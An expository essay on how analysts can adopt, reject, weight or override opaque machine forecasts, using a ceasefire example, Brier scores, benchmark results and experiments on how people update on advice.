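# How analysts handle machine forecasts they cannot inspect: adopting, rejecting and explaining opaque predictions

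## The problem: an accurate forecast, no usable reasons and an analyst who disagrees

Suppose an analyst at a foreign ministry follows a civil war in which a ceasefire has held for five months. Her minister asks how likely the ceasefire is to collapse within 90 days, and she answers 20%. Her reasons are that both armies are short of ammunition, the neighbouring state that pays one of them wants quiet before its own election, and commanders on both sides earn money from the trade that now crosses the ceasefire line. Then a machine forecasting system with a good record gives 60% for the same question, with no reasons she can check.

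Her picture of ammunition, paymasters and trade is a mental model, a person's working understanding of what causes what in a situation, used to explain and predict it. The 60% is an opaque forecast, a machine prediction whose user cannot check which evidence or reasoning produced it. The two conflict, and she cannot tell from the number alone where they differ. The system's data may have included a troop movement that she missed, or the 60% may reflect little more than how often ceasefires fail in other wars, which she had already taken into account.

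She can adopt the machine's forecast, wholly or almost wholly, by reporting 60% or 57%. She can reject it by staying at about 20%. She can also make a partial adjustment, to 35% for example, which is easy to forget when people describe the choice as all or nothing.

Integration, which is harder than any of these, means combining the forecast with her own evidence so that her probability and her understanding of the war change consistently. She might ask what would have to be true for 60% to be right, notice that her whole account assumes the neighbour is still paying, make some calls, learn that the last two payments came late, and end at 45% with a different account of the war. If she moves to 45% without changing her account, she has only split the difference and cannot use that account to explain her new number.

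Adopting the forecast can also lead the analyst to rationalise, which means justifying a judgment with reasons that she found afterwards and that played no part in it. Suppose she accepts the 60%, and only then looks for reasons to support it and writes in her memo that hardliners have been gaining ground. That may be true, but she could probably have found an equally good reason for a forecast of 5%.

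This matters because ministers need more than the number. In *The Limits of Prediction*, a CIA analyst writing as Bobby W. (2019) cites a former head of analysis at the agency, who said that analysts are best at scouting reports on the opposing team, while policymakers expect to hear the final score. With the scouting report, a minister can ask the next question, such as whether sending more monitors would help. De Neufville (2026) makes the same point from the forecasters' side in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so, and he adds that a probability alone is more useful to researchers who study accuracy.

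### Scoring the disagreement

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For the ceasefire, there are four possible scores.

| | Analyst (20%) | Machine (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| The ceasefire collapses | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
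| The ceasefire holds | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that, because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If the true chance of collapse is p and she states f, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, which she cannot reduce. The second is the penalty for being wrong about p, and it is zero only when f = p. If the gap were not squared, a forecaster who thought an event 60% likely would do best by announcing 100%.

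The expected score depends on p, though, and nobody ever observes p. The minister sees only whether the ceasefire held. A collapse would embarrass the analyst, but her 20% allowed for it one time in five. A collapse is three times as likely if 60% was right as if 20% was, so a minister who began with no view about whom to trust should then favour the machine by three to one. If the ceasefire holds, the odds are two to one for the analyst. Either outcome is some evidence, but far from conclusive. Telling the two forecasters apart with ordinary statistical confidence would take about twenty separate questions on which they disagreed this widely, and many more if the gaps were smaller. The analyst therefore can't rely on this case to settle whom to believe, and has to judge by the machine's record on other questions.

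### Why she cannot check the reasons

The company that built the system may keep it secret. For example, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that tests forecasters, describes the firm Torchcast's leading entries using what the firm was willing to disclose. A proprietary arrangement of AI agents analyses the question, gathers evidence and produces a probability. Outsiders could check a withheld model if its owner chose to open it.

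Openness would not help much with a system too complex to follow. Cassi AI, another firm in the same announcement, has described its method in outline. Software breaks the question into sub-questions, runs searches, filters the results for relevance and date, and passes them to several models. A further model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast. An analyst could read every intermediate text and still be unable to say why the forecast was 60% rather than 40%.

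The analyst has the opposite experience with a language model, an AI system that produces text. It gives fluent, well-organised reasons on request, but they may not be what produced the number. The economist and columnist Tim Harford remarks that experts and language models are both good at "plausible self-justification" (Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). This may be the worst case for the analyst, because the forecast does not look opaque. A single product can be secret and complicated and also give glib explanations.

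### How accurate the machines have become

Five years ago an analyst could have ignored the 60% without much worry, but she can't now. The best evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who proved unusually accurate in earlier geopolitical tournaments. It reports a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which perfect foresight earns 100 and always answering 50% earns 50. By Harford's account in October 2026, superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. In Brier scores, the gap between the superforecasters and the best machines is less than 0.001.

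The machines closed that gap quickly. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model at a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. When the institute later introduced the index, Kučinskas and colleagues projected the trend in a straight line to parity in May 2027, with a wide margin either way. In July 2026 the institute announced that parity had probably been reached. Its test could not distinguish the superforecasters from Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or from entries by xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets, where the price of a bet can be read as a probability.

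The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the machines have answered different ones since, so the institute comparing them adjusts statistically for difficulty. It concedes that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, objects that the humans worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. It also objects that many of the questions are more like lookups in a sports or climate database than the problems governments bring to forecasters. These objections are fair, even though the firm has a commercial interest in making them.

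A separate contest with fresh human forecasts addresses the first of them. The forecasting platform Metaculus pits ten professionals as a team against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they won the summer 2026 round by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance easily explains (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The large leads that Good Judgment had cited as evidence for its side have disappeared.

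ForecastBench shows its contestants the market price when it asks for a forecast on a market question. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) compared each of 527 sets of forecasts with simply submitting that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the specialised systems' tools, scored 68.1 on these questions when shown the price and 51.5 without it, which is little better than an uninformed guess. Dominus could not tell whether any particular system had copied the price or reached a similar number by other means, so the opacity problem also affects the benchmark scores.

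If an active market covers the ceasefire, the machine's 60% may come mostly from the market, which the analyst can check herself. If no market covers it, part of the machine's good record comes from questions easier than hers.

In finance the machine's opponents are the analysts themselves. For Roberts (2026), in *AI beats analysts in predicting quarterly earnings, study shows*, *Fortune* magazine and the start-up Samaya picked 50 large companies, and Samaya filed a forecast of revenue or earnings per share for each at least a day before its results came out. Its forecasts landed closer than the consensus of Wall Street analysts for 40 of the 50. Coin-flipping would almost never produce that score. Still, all fifty results came from a single quarter in one economy, so they are not fifty independent tests. The defeats are instructive too. Samaya's chief executive said they tended to involve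 very large companies on which a great deal of private research exists, most of it absent from the system's training material. Evidence that the person has and the machine may lack is private information, and it is the best reason an analyst can have for holding her ground. (Elsewhere the race is level: a model at the Czech central bank misses quarterly GDP by 0.22 percentage points on average and the bank's economists by 0.21, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026).)

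Some people doubt that machine forecasting will ever carry over from company earnings to civil wars. Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that the data on closed or hostile states are thin and sometimes deliberately false, that systems trained on the past will miss unprecedented events, and that governments, unlike the weather, react to what others do. His main example is the Cuban missile crisis. With no spy-plane photographs for 38 days, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles in Cuba, since it had never done such a thing before.

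But humans made that mistake. Bobby W. cites an official review from 1983 that found the same fault, a "prejudice toward continuity", in the intelligence agencies' worst estimates. Brenner's argument shows that geopolitical forecasts will stay uncertain whoever makes them, but not whether the analyst's 20% is better than the machine's 60%. Brenner's point about data still holds, because an analyst with good sources inside a closed country may well know things that no public record contains.

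Another limit is that the machine's forecast may be excellent and still give the minister little help in deciding how to respond. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports from conversations with specialists that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at predicting whether something will happen. The same specialists still rated them below top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how the odds change if the monitors leave, and there are hardly any studies of properly causal forecasts.

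### The dilemma as a claim

On one account, the analyst can only adopt the 60% and make up a story for it, or reject it and make a worse decision. The closest account in the research literature is less stark. In *Sensemaking and AI*, Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) contrast blind acceptance and blind refusal with a third response, in which people work to understand the suggestion and then choose how far to use it. They interpret earlier studies as showing that people who disagree with an opaque system mostly accept or refuse its suggestions blindly. Their own experiments suggest that the choice depends on how well the person's mental model has matched events. According to IESEG's summary of the work, *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, people whose expectations were being met tended to dismiss a contradictory suggestion, often assuming that the AI was malfunctioning. When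 their expectations unexpectedly failed, they were more likely to accept the suggestion blindly, and some abandoned the original task to look for explanations that would justify it. If the ceasefire analyst follows this pattern, she will probably reject the 60%, because her picture of the situation has held up for five months.

The two-way dilemma contains three claims, which have to be tested separately because any of them could be false while the others are true.

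The first is that people either adopt the machine's forecast or keep their own estimate. If so, the final estimates of many analysts in this position should cluster near 20% and near 60%, with few in between. Averages cannot show this, because the mean would be 40% whether everybody met halfway or half adopted the forecast and half refused it.

The second claim is that analysts who adopt the forecast rationalise. This is true only if they give reasons about the war that they found afterwards and that did not influence their decision. An analyst who writes "I have moved to 60% because this system has been right more often than I have" has adopted the number without rationalising.

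The third is that rejecters decide worse, but that depends on how well they forecast on their own. A superforecaster scoring 68.9 who ignored a machine scoring 68.8 would lose no accuracy on average compared with adopting its number, though she might lose some compared with combining the two. Someone with the ordinary person's score of 62.8 would lose a good deal. Most working analysts have never had their forecasts scored and do not know which of the two they resemble. Decision quality also depends on the consequences of errors, not just on accuracy. If the ministry evacuates its staff whenever the risk of collapse passes 10%, forecasts of 20% and 60% lead to the same decision.

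## Deciding how much weight the forecast deserves

An analyst can estimate how far to move her own forecast towards a machine's without knowing how the machine produced it. She writes down her forecast before looking at the machine's, compares the two track records on similar questions, estimates how much the two sets of errors overlap, and combines the two forecasts. People tend to skip writing down their own forecast first, which makes the later steps less reliable.

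### Writing down one's own forecast first

Suppose the ceasefire analyst would have said 20% on her own, but she sees the machine's 60% first and settles on 45% as her own view. Her 45% already includes much of the machine's forecast. If she then averages it with the 60%, she counts the machine's forecast twice, and nobody can later reconstruct what she would have concluded from her own evidence.

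A written first estimate also lets her measure what she did with the advice. The usual measure is weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an analyst starts at 20%, sees a machine forecast of 60% and ends at 35%, she has moved 15 of the 40 points toward the machine, a weight of 0.375. Staying at 20% gives a weight of 0 and moving to 60% gives 1. A final answer of 57% gives 0.925, which is effectively adoption. The ratio means very little when the two forecasts nearly agree. For example, an analyst who starts at 58%, sees 60% and settles on 55% for an unrelated reason gets a weight of −1.5.

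Weight of advice measures how far a person moved toward the advice. She needs both forecasters' records to judge whether 0.375 was too little or too much, because that depends on how good each forecaster is.

### Comparing records on similar questions

A machine may be less accurate in a new setting than its vendor advertises. Liu, Raji and colleagues give a medical example in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). American hospitals widely use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Liu and colleagues conclude that many buyers cannot rely on vendors' performance figures, because the developers usually built the system for other people, tasks or settings.

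For the ceasefire, the relevant record would be the machine's forecasts about armed conflicts over a few months, made without a betting market to copy. There may be only a dozen of these. The machine's full record is much longer, but it includes sports results and exchange rates. A sensible compromise is to start from the full record and adjust only as far as the few relevant forecasts justify. To compare herself with the machine, the analyst also needs her own forecasts on the same questions. If she forecast coups while the machine forecast interest rates, the gap between their scores would partly reflect which questions were harder.

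### Calculating the best weight

Assume for now that neither forecaster runs systematically high or low. Let h be the typical size of the analyst's error (its standard deviation), m the typical size of the machine's, and r the correlation between them. The correlation is 0 if their errors have nothing to do with each other and approaches 1 if they nearly always miss in the same direction and in proportion. If she puts weight w on the machine and 1 − w on herself, the average squared error of the combination is

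V(w) = (1 − w)²h² + w²m² + 2w(1 − w)rhm

The last term is the price of shared mistakes. To find the weight with the smallest squared error, differentiate with respect to w and set the result to zero:

w = (h² − rhm) / (h² + m² − 2rhm)

Suppose the analyst's forecasts typically miss by 15 percentage points and the machine's by 10, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then rhm = 45, and the best weight for the machine's forecast is (225 − 45) / (225 + 100 − 90) = 180/235, or about 0.77. With that weight, the analyst would move the ceasefire forecast from 20% to about 51%.

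| What the analyst does | Typical error if r = 0.3 | Typical error if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the machine's forecast | 15 | 15 |
| Adopts it | 10 | 10 |
| Splits the difference | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| Uses the best weight | 9.3 (w = 0.77) | 9.99 (w = 1.04) |

When the correlation r between their errors is 0.7, the best weight on the machine's forecast exceeds 1, as it does whenever r is greater than m/h, here 0.67. Taken literally, this means she should go slightly beyond the machine's forecast, to about 62%, because her own lower estimate now mainly indicates the direction of their shared error. The gain over adopting the machine's forecast is only a hundredth of a point, and any mistake about r would wipe it out, so for practical purposes her estimate adds nothing. The more accurate the machine is relative to her, the less correlated their errors must be for her estimate to help.

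In this example, when r is 0.3, rejecting the forecast is 5.7 points less accurate than using the best combination, while adopting it is only 0.7 points less accurate. An analyst who does not want to calculate the best combination should therefore adopt the forecast. The example assumes that the machine is better. If the 15 and the 10 were swapped, she should mostly keep her own number.

There is an obvious difficulty with using the formula. The errors h and m are distances from the true probability of each event, which nobody observes. Fortunately she doesn't need them. Call her average Brier score on past questions B₁, the machine's score on the same questions B₂, and the average squared gap between their forecasts D. The weight that would have given the best Brier score is

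w = ½ + (B₁ − B₂) / 2D

Subtracting one Brier score from the other removes the unavoidable uncertainty about events that both contain. D reflects how much the forecasters' errors overlap, because forecasters who make the same mistakes seldom disagree by much. If she scored 0.190, the machine scored 0.1775, and they typically differed by about 15 points (D = 0.0235), the machine's weight is again 0.77. Two equally good forecasters should each get half the weight, however much their errors overlap.

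She needs many questions to estimate the weight precisely. With scores like these, a record of 20 questions gives a weight with a standard error of about 0.6, which is close to useless, and 200 questions reduce it to about 0.2. Few analysts will ever score 200 forecasts against the same machine. The method is still useful because a small error in the weight adds little to the forecast error. In the first column of the table, missing the best weight by 0.2 in either direction raises the typical error only from 9.3 to 9.8, and any weight between 0.53 and 1 beats plain adoption. If she judges roughly that the machine is clearly but not overwhelmingly better, she will usually choose a weight in that range.

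### What the analyst cannot work out from the record

A weight based on a model's track record is an average over many past questions. An analyst may know something unusual about the current question, and if she can't inspect the forecast, it is hard to tell whether the model has already taken that into account.

Suppose she holds a confidential report that the commanders on both sides have renewed their trading agreement. She judges that the report lowers the odds of collapse (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by a factor of four. The machine's 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. She can't tell from the forecast alone whether the machine's data included the report. If it didn't, she should divide the odds by four, which gives 0.375, or a probability of 27%. If it did, the 60% already reflects the report and she should leave it unchanged.

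If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her best answer is about 44%, midway between the right figures for the two cases and about 16 points from each. Not knowing whether one document was in the machine's data therefore worsens her expected Brier score by 0.027, roughly two-thirds of the gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench.

Dividing by four counts the report twice if the machine has already used it. The opposite mistake is to treat separate evidence as if it had already been counted. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. After one flag, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. After two flags based on separate evidence, the chance is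 83%. If the doctor and the system were both reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray, the chance would still be 6.5%.

The weighted average could not have reached 83%, because an average lies between the numbers that go into it. Averaging works well when both forecasts are noisy readings of much the same evidence. When the evidence is separate, the analyst should multiply the odds, and the result can be higher or lower than both forecasts. She has to know what evidence the machine used to choose between the two methods.

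Amin and colleagues build a model of a person who always assumes the evidence is separate, a habit they call correlation neglect. Both the person and the AI average a selection of clues from a common pool, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already had. Measure the precision of a source as one divided by its squared error. Working through their equations, the AI's advice leaves this person worse off than no advice when

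precision of the AI < (2λ − 1) × precision of what the person already knew

The advice never hurts when the overlap is one half or less, because the right-hand side is then zero or negative. With an overlap of three-quarters, it hurts if the AI is less than half as precise as the person. The damage is therefore greatest when a mediocre AI's forecast rests on evidence the expert already has, and she takes the agreement for confirmation.

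Correlation neglect does much less harm when the machine is clearly better than the analyst. An analyst who ignored the 0.3 correlation in the worked example would give the machine a weight of 0.69 instead of 0.77, and her typical error would rise from 9.3 to 9.4. But she would be overconfident in her answer, and she would still be exposed to the all-or-nothing problem of the confidential report.

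In the model, if the AI improves by drawing more clues at random from the same sources, λ stays about the same, so the overlap depends more on the field than on the particular system. Someone choosing a machine can therefore infer little from a better benchmark score about how much the new version will add to what an expert knows. Real developers do not collect data at random and sometimes add new kinds of source, so the claim is weaker over a decade than over a year.

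In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), quotes the researchers' conclusion that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help.

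### Using one weight for everything

When analysts don't know what information a machine has used, the obvious response is to give all its forecasts the same weight. People do this even when they could do better. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. For some products, they had useful information that the algorithm lacked, but they tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight whether they had such information or not. As a result, they followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something extra and not closely enough when they didn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

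A weight calculated from past scores is therefore a good starting point for an ordinary question, but a poor guide when the analyst holds a rare document on the question. A ministry presumably employs her to answer questions of that kind.

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which inputs the algorithm used but not how it combined them. Error fell by 25%. For the ceasefire analyst, this would mean getting a list of the machine's sources, so she could check whether the report was among them. She still wouldn't know why the machine arrived at 60%. In a third experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's forecast using only their private information. Error fell by 34%.

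*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* applies a similar idea by having a manager ask how far the algorithm's number should move to account for information it did not use, instead of asking for a full forecast. Under the paper's assumptions, the answers lead to more accurate predictions when human judgment contains random error, because that error then affects only the adjustment and not everything the algorithm had already handled.

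Writing down her own forecast first and adjusting the machine's forecast serve different purposes for the analyst. Her first forecast builds the record and protects her independent view. Adjusting the machine's forecast is a better way to use a particular piece of private information, provided she knows the machine lacks it. With an opaque forecast she often won't know, and then she has to weigh the two cases as she did with the report.

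### Learning to work with an opaque adviser

With enough practice, the analyst may learn when the machine tends to be missing something, and its developers may learn what sort of advice helps her. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* that this learning is very slow in bad cases.

In their model, the machine receives information and makes a recommendation. The person considers the recommendation along with her own information, then acts, and both get feedback on how well the action turned out. The machine chooses from a fixed list of N₁ decision rules, and the person from a fixed list of N₂. Regret measures how much less reward they earn over T rounds than they would have earned with the pair of rules that works best together.

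If both sides have the same information and know each other's lists, they can keep expected regret at or below √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)), where K is the number of possible actions. If each side has private information, or if neither can see the other's list (which the paper calls opacity), there are problems on which every learning method has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times √(TN₁). Either condition alone is enough, even if the person follows one fixed rule and has only two actions to choose from.

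The important change is that the number of rules is now outside the logarithm. If the machine's list grows from a thousand rules to a million while the person keeps to a single rule, the first expression grows by a factor of 1.4 and the second by a factor of 32. In the easy case, both sides learn about many rules from each round. In the hard case, the machine cannot tell what the person would have done with different advice, so it has to try its rules more or less one at a time.

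This worst-case theorem concerns repeated advice and does not give analysts a numerical weight for a single forecast. Bordt and von Luxburg also describe conditions under which learning is fast, for example when each side can learn to choose good actions independently of the other. Still, a ministry that handles a few dozen comparable questions a year should not rely on experience alone to teach its analysts how to interpret the machine's forecasts.

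*Human and Machine* (2024), a theory of limited attention, is more encouraging. It models a person who must make an effort to examine evidence closely and who decides how much effort is worthwhile. The machine gives her accurate but sometimes incomplete information at no effort. In this model, the machine always improves her overall accuracy, but it can make a particular kind of error, such as false alarms, more common. It can also make her work harder, which happens when she is already most stretched by time pressure or other tasks. ESMT Berlin (2023), a business school, warned in its publicity for the research that adding a machine "can be counter-productive". If a ministry evacuates its staff on every alarm, the harm from more false alarms could outweigh the benefit of better overall accuracy.

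The favorable result about accuracy assumes that the person makes the best use of whatever she attends to. Amin and colleagues drop that assumption, and in their model accurate advice can cause harm. The theories therefore don't settle the practical question, but experiments can show how people actually respond.

### How people weigh the advice they get

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment on guessing ages in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, July 2026). DGP stands for data-generating process, which here means whatever produces the advice. Each of 377 US residents saw 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave the advice "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. Their chance of a bonus depended on a randomly chosen answer,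 from before or after the advice, which gave them a reason to take both answers seriously. After dropping a few rounds that ran out of time, the researchers had 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice.

Participants were on the right side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before the advice and in 66.2% after it. The assistant was right in 76.3% of cases, and 91% of the participants would have done better by simply following it than they did with their final answers.

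Participants kept their first answer 78.6% of the time. Some of that is understandable, because the assistant agreed with them in 62.5% of cases and they may have seen no reason to change. But even if every revision followed a disagreement, they must have kept their answer in about two out of five disagreements. Thirty-two participants, or 8.5%, never changed an answer.

When people did respond, those who had been most certain changed their answers the most. Among first answers of 10% or less, an "Over 21" announcement raised the average from 2.5% to 31.8%. When the first answer was just on the wrong side of 50%, the average change was about 8 points.

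Kovach and colleagues compared three rules that might describe this behaviour. One is a loosened version of Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability. In this version, people multiply their odds by the strength of the evidence but may give too much or too little weight to either. Under this rule, someone who is nearly certain hardly changes their estimate. With the assistant's real hit rates, strict Bayesian updating would take someone from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the loosened rule fitted to the data gives about 10%, both far below 31.8%.

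A contraction rule does better. It moves each person's belief a fixed share of the way towards one typical belief. After an "Over 21" announcement, the estimated move is 30% of the way to 85%, so someone at 2.5% would rise to 27%. The rule also oddly implies that someone already at 95% would drop to 92% on hearing that the assistant agreed.

Inertial updating avoids this. A person whose belief already fits the advice keeps it, and anyone else moves part of the way to the nearest belief that fits, which is 50% in the simplest version. People move an estimated 56% of the way, so a belief of 2.5% becomes 29%. With only one adjustable number, this rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in people's answers, the same as contraction did with four adjustable numbers. The loosened Bayes' rule captured 42%. A more flexible inertial rule, in which people can differ over how much "more likely"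 means, captured 95%.

When the researchers compared the two rules person by person, the flexible inertial rule was the better fit for 62% of participants and the loosened Bayesian rule for the other 38%.

Publishing a track record may not be enough to help people weigh a forecast sensibly. The researchers told about half the participants how accurate the assistant was, overall and for each type of face, but this made no meaningful difference to how people updated. Those participants had the main information they needed to work out a sensible weight, but they seem not to have done the calculation. This is a good reason to have analysts do it on paper.

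The experiment is limited as evidence about how analysts weigh forecasts. "More likely Over 21" is not a probability, so participants had no number to adopt, and their exact weight of advice cannot be calculated. They spent a median of four seconds on their first answer, and none had the kind of causal account that an analyst builds over months.

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) gave people numerical advice. Their 69 participants, who took part as a university course assignment, played city managers and forecast quantities such as how many applications a grant programme would receive. They made a first forecast, saw advice under one of three labels and then made a final forecast. The researchers had set all the advice beforehand, so no live AI system was involved.

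They then looked for the single weight that best fitted all the final forecasts for each label.

| Label on the advice | Fitted weight (95% interval) | Average weight of advice per person |
|---|---|---|
| The city's own AI system | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| A personal AI assistant | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| A human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The intervals are too wide to rank the three labels, and each label came with different tasks in a fixed order. The gap between the two columns of weights is more informative. The fitted weight counts a round more heavily the further the advice lay from the first forecast, while the average treats rounds much more equally. For the average, the researchers also left out rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first forecast and cut off ratios outside the range from 0 to 1. The fitted weights are higher, which suggests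 that people moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was far from their first forecast, much as the surest participants did in the age experiment. A few very large revisions could also explain the gap.

In the worked example, a weight of 0.4 on the machine's forecast would be too low. It gives a typical error of 10.9, compared with 9.7 for a weight of 0.6, 10 for adopting the machine's forecast outright, and 15 for the analyst's forecast alone. The comparison is only illustrative, because the right weight in the city game depended on how good that game's advice was.

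People may underweight a machine's forecast because they distrust the machine or because they overrate their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) separated these causes in a fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. When the AI was confident, people who saw its probability estimate did worse than if they had followed it. They gave the AI's predictions about the right weight but gave their own impressions far too much. The explanation in the radiologist study was instead too little trust in the AI, so the cause may differ between lay people and specialists. Where overconfidence is the cause, showing analysts their own past scores should help more than praising the machine further.

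These experiments do not settle whether people either adopt a forecast fully or reject it. In the age experiment, a great many answers did not change at all, which fits rejection, but the experiment could not test for full adoption because it gave people no number to adopt. In the city game, people could have adopted the advice exactly, but the published weights are averages, so they could reflect either partial adjustment or a mix of people who adopted the advice and people who rejected it.

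Two groups can give a forecast the same average weight and differ in accuracy. In the worked example, the typical error is 10.9 if everyone moves 40% of the way to the forecast, but 13.2 if four people in ten adopt it and six ignore it. Readers could tell these groups apart only if researchers published the spread of individual weights for each disagreement with the forecast.

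## Deciding whether to override the forecast

When an analyst and a machine disagree, the analyst can usually weigh the two forecasts by their track records. Occasionally, though, she knows a fact so important that the machine's record on other questions hardly matters. She can then override the forecast, which means departing from it deliberately and writing down why.

The psychologist Paul Meehl (1958), in *When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?*, gave the example that researchers still use. A sociologist's formula uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of 90%. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken his leg, nobody would stick to 90%. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred among the cases used to build it.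 Meehl advised overruling a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

A fact that is true of most cases can't justify an override in this way. Armies are presumably often short of ammunition after months of war, so the rate at which past ceasefires failed already reflects such shortages. Forecasts from a machine trained on those ceasefires therefore account for the shortages, even if the training data never mentioned ammunition.

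### A broken-leg test

An analyst can use Meehl's example as a test for overriding a forecast. She states in one sentence the fact that makes her doubt the forecast, checks whether the machine's data could have included it, and estimates how much it should change the odds. She then records the override before anyone knows the outcome, and scores it afterwards.

None of the ceasefire analyst's original reasons for her 20% forecast justifies an override. Reporters have covered the ammunition shortage, the date of the neighbour's election is public, and trade across a front line is not unusual. She already accounts for those reasons when she gives weight to her own forecast.

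Suppose one of the commanders tells her over dinner that he is finished with fighting. The machine's forecast cannot have included this, but the remark is weak evidence, because a commander planning an attack would probably say the same. If she thinks that eight in ten commanders who were planning an attack would say it, and nine in ten who were not, the odds of collapse fall by a ninth. That lowers the probability from 60% to 57%, which is too small a change to be worth making.

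A week later she learns something better. The ministry's defence attaché reports in a secret cable that the neighbouring state has cut off fuel to the army it pays, and will not restore it until after the election in four months' time. The machine produced its 60% on Monday and the cut-off began on Tuesday. She guesses that an army would have lost its fuel in about one in fifty ceasefires that were about to collapse, and in one in ten that were about to hold. The news should therefore divide the odds of collapse by five, from 1.5 to 0.3, which is a probability of 23%. (Her own 20% did not allow for the cut-off either. If she starts from the 51% that she reached by weighing the two forecasts, she ends at 17%.)

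Her guesses about fuel are rough, but the override can improve her forecast even if they are wrong. If the machine's 60% was right before the news, moving to 23% improves her expected Brier score as long as the true probability is now below about 42%, the midpoint of the two. That holds if the news should divide the odds by more than 2.1. She divided them by five, so the override would still help if the right factor were half that.

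She could not tell whether the machine already had the report on the commanders' trading agreement. Here she can tell from the dates. When the dates don't settle it, she can run the machine again with and without the fact in the question and compare the answers, although a ministry can hardly enter a secret cable into a private company's system. She should also check the date of the forecast she is overriding. If the forecast has dropped to 35% by Thursday, rumours of the cut-off may have reached the machine's sources, and she should not divide the odds by five again.

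Her record of the override might look like this.

| Entry | Ceasefire override |
|---|---|
| Machine's forecast | 60%, produced on Monday |
| Fact | Neighbour cut off one army's fuel on Tuesday, until after its election |
| Could the machine have known? | No, the cut-off came later and is secret |
| Effect on the odds of collapse | Divide by 5 |
| Override | 23% |
| Effect on the Brier score if the ceasefire holds | 0.31 better than the machine's |
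| Effect on the Brier score if it collapses | 0.43 worse than the machine's |

If her estimates are sound, about twenty overrides of this size would be enough to show that they help. She should also log the facts she considered but did not act on, like the dinner conversation, because she cannot tell from a list of overrides alone that she makes too few.

The direction of her overrides matters too. Adjusting for the fuel cut-off moved her from 60% almost exactly back to her first estimate, which should make her a little suspicious. If every exception she finds supports her first estimate, she is probably looking for exceptions only when she dislikes the forecast.

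### Mistaking a disagreement for a broken leg

People easily believe that the case in front of them is an exception. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes experiments in which 89 participants worked with seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were better than the participant and some worse, and some stated their confidence more reliably than others. Advice improved participants' performance, but by less than it could have, and this shortfall was largest when the adviser was best. The researchers attribute it partly to participants' excessive faith in their own judgment. Participants also struggled to apply what they knew about an adviser in general to a particular decision, as if they thought the adviser usually knew more, but "not in this particular case". Informing them of their own ability and the adviser's did not solve the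 problem.

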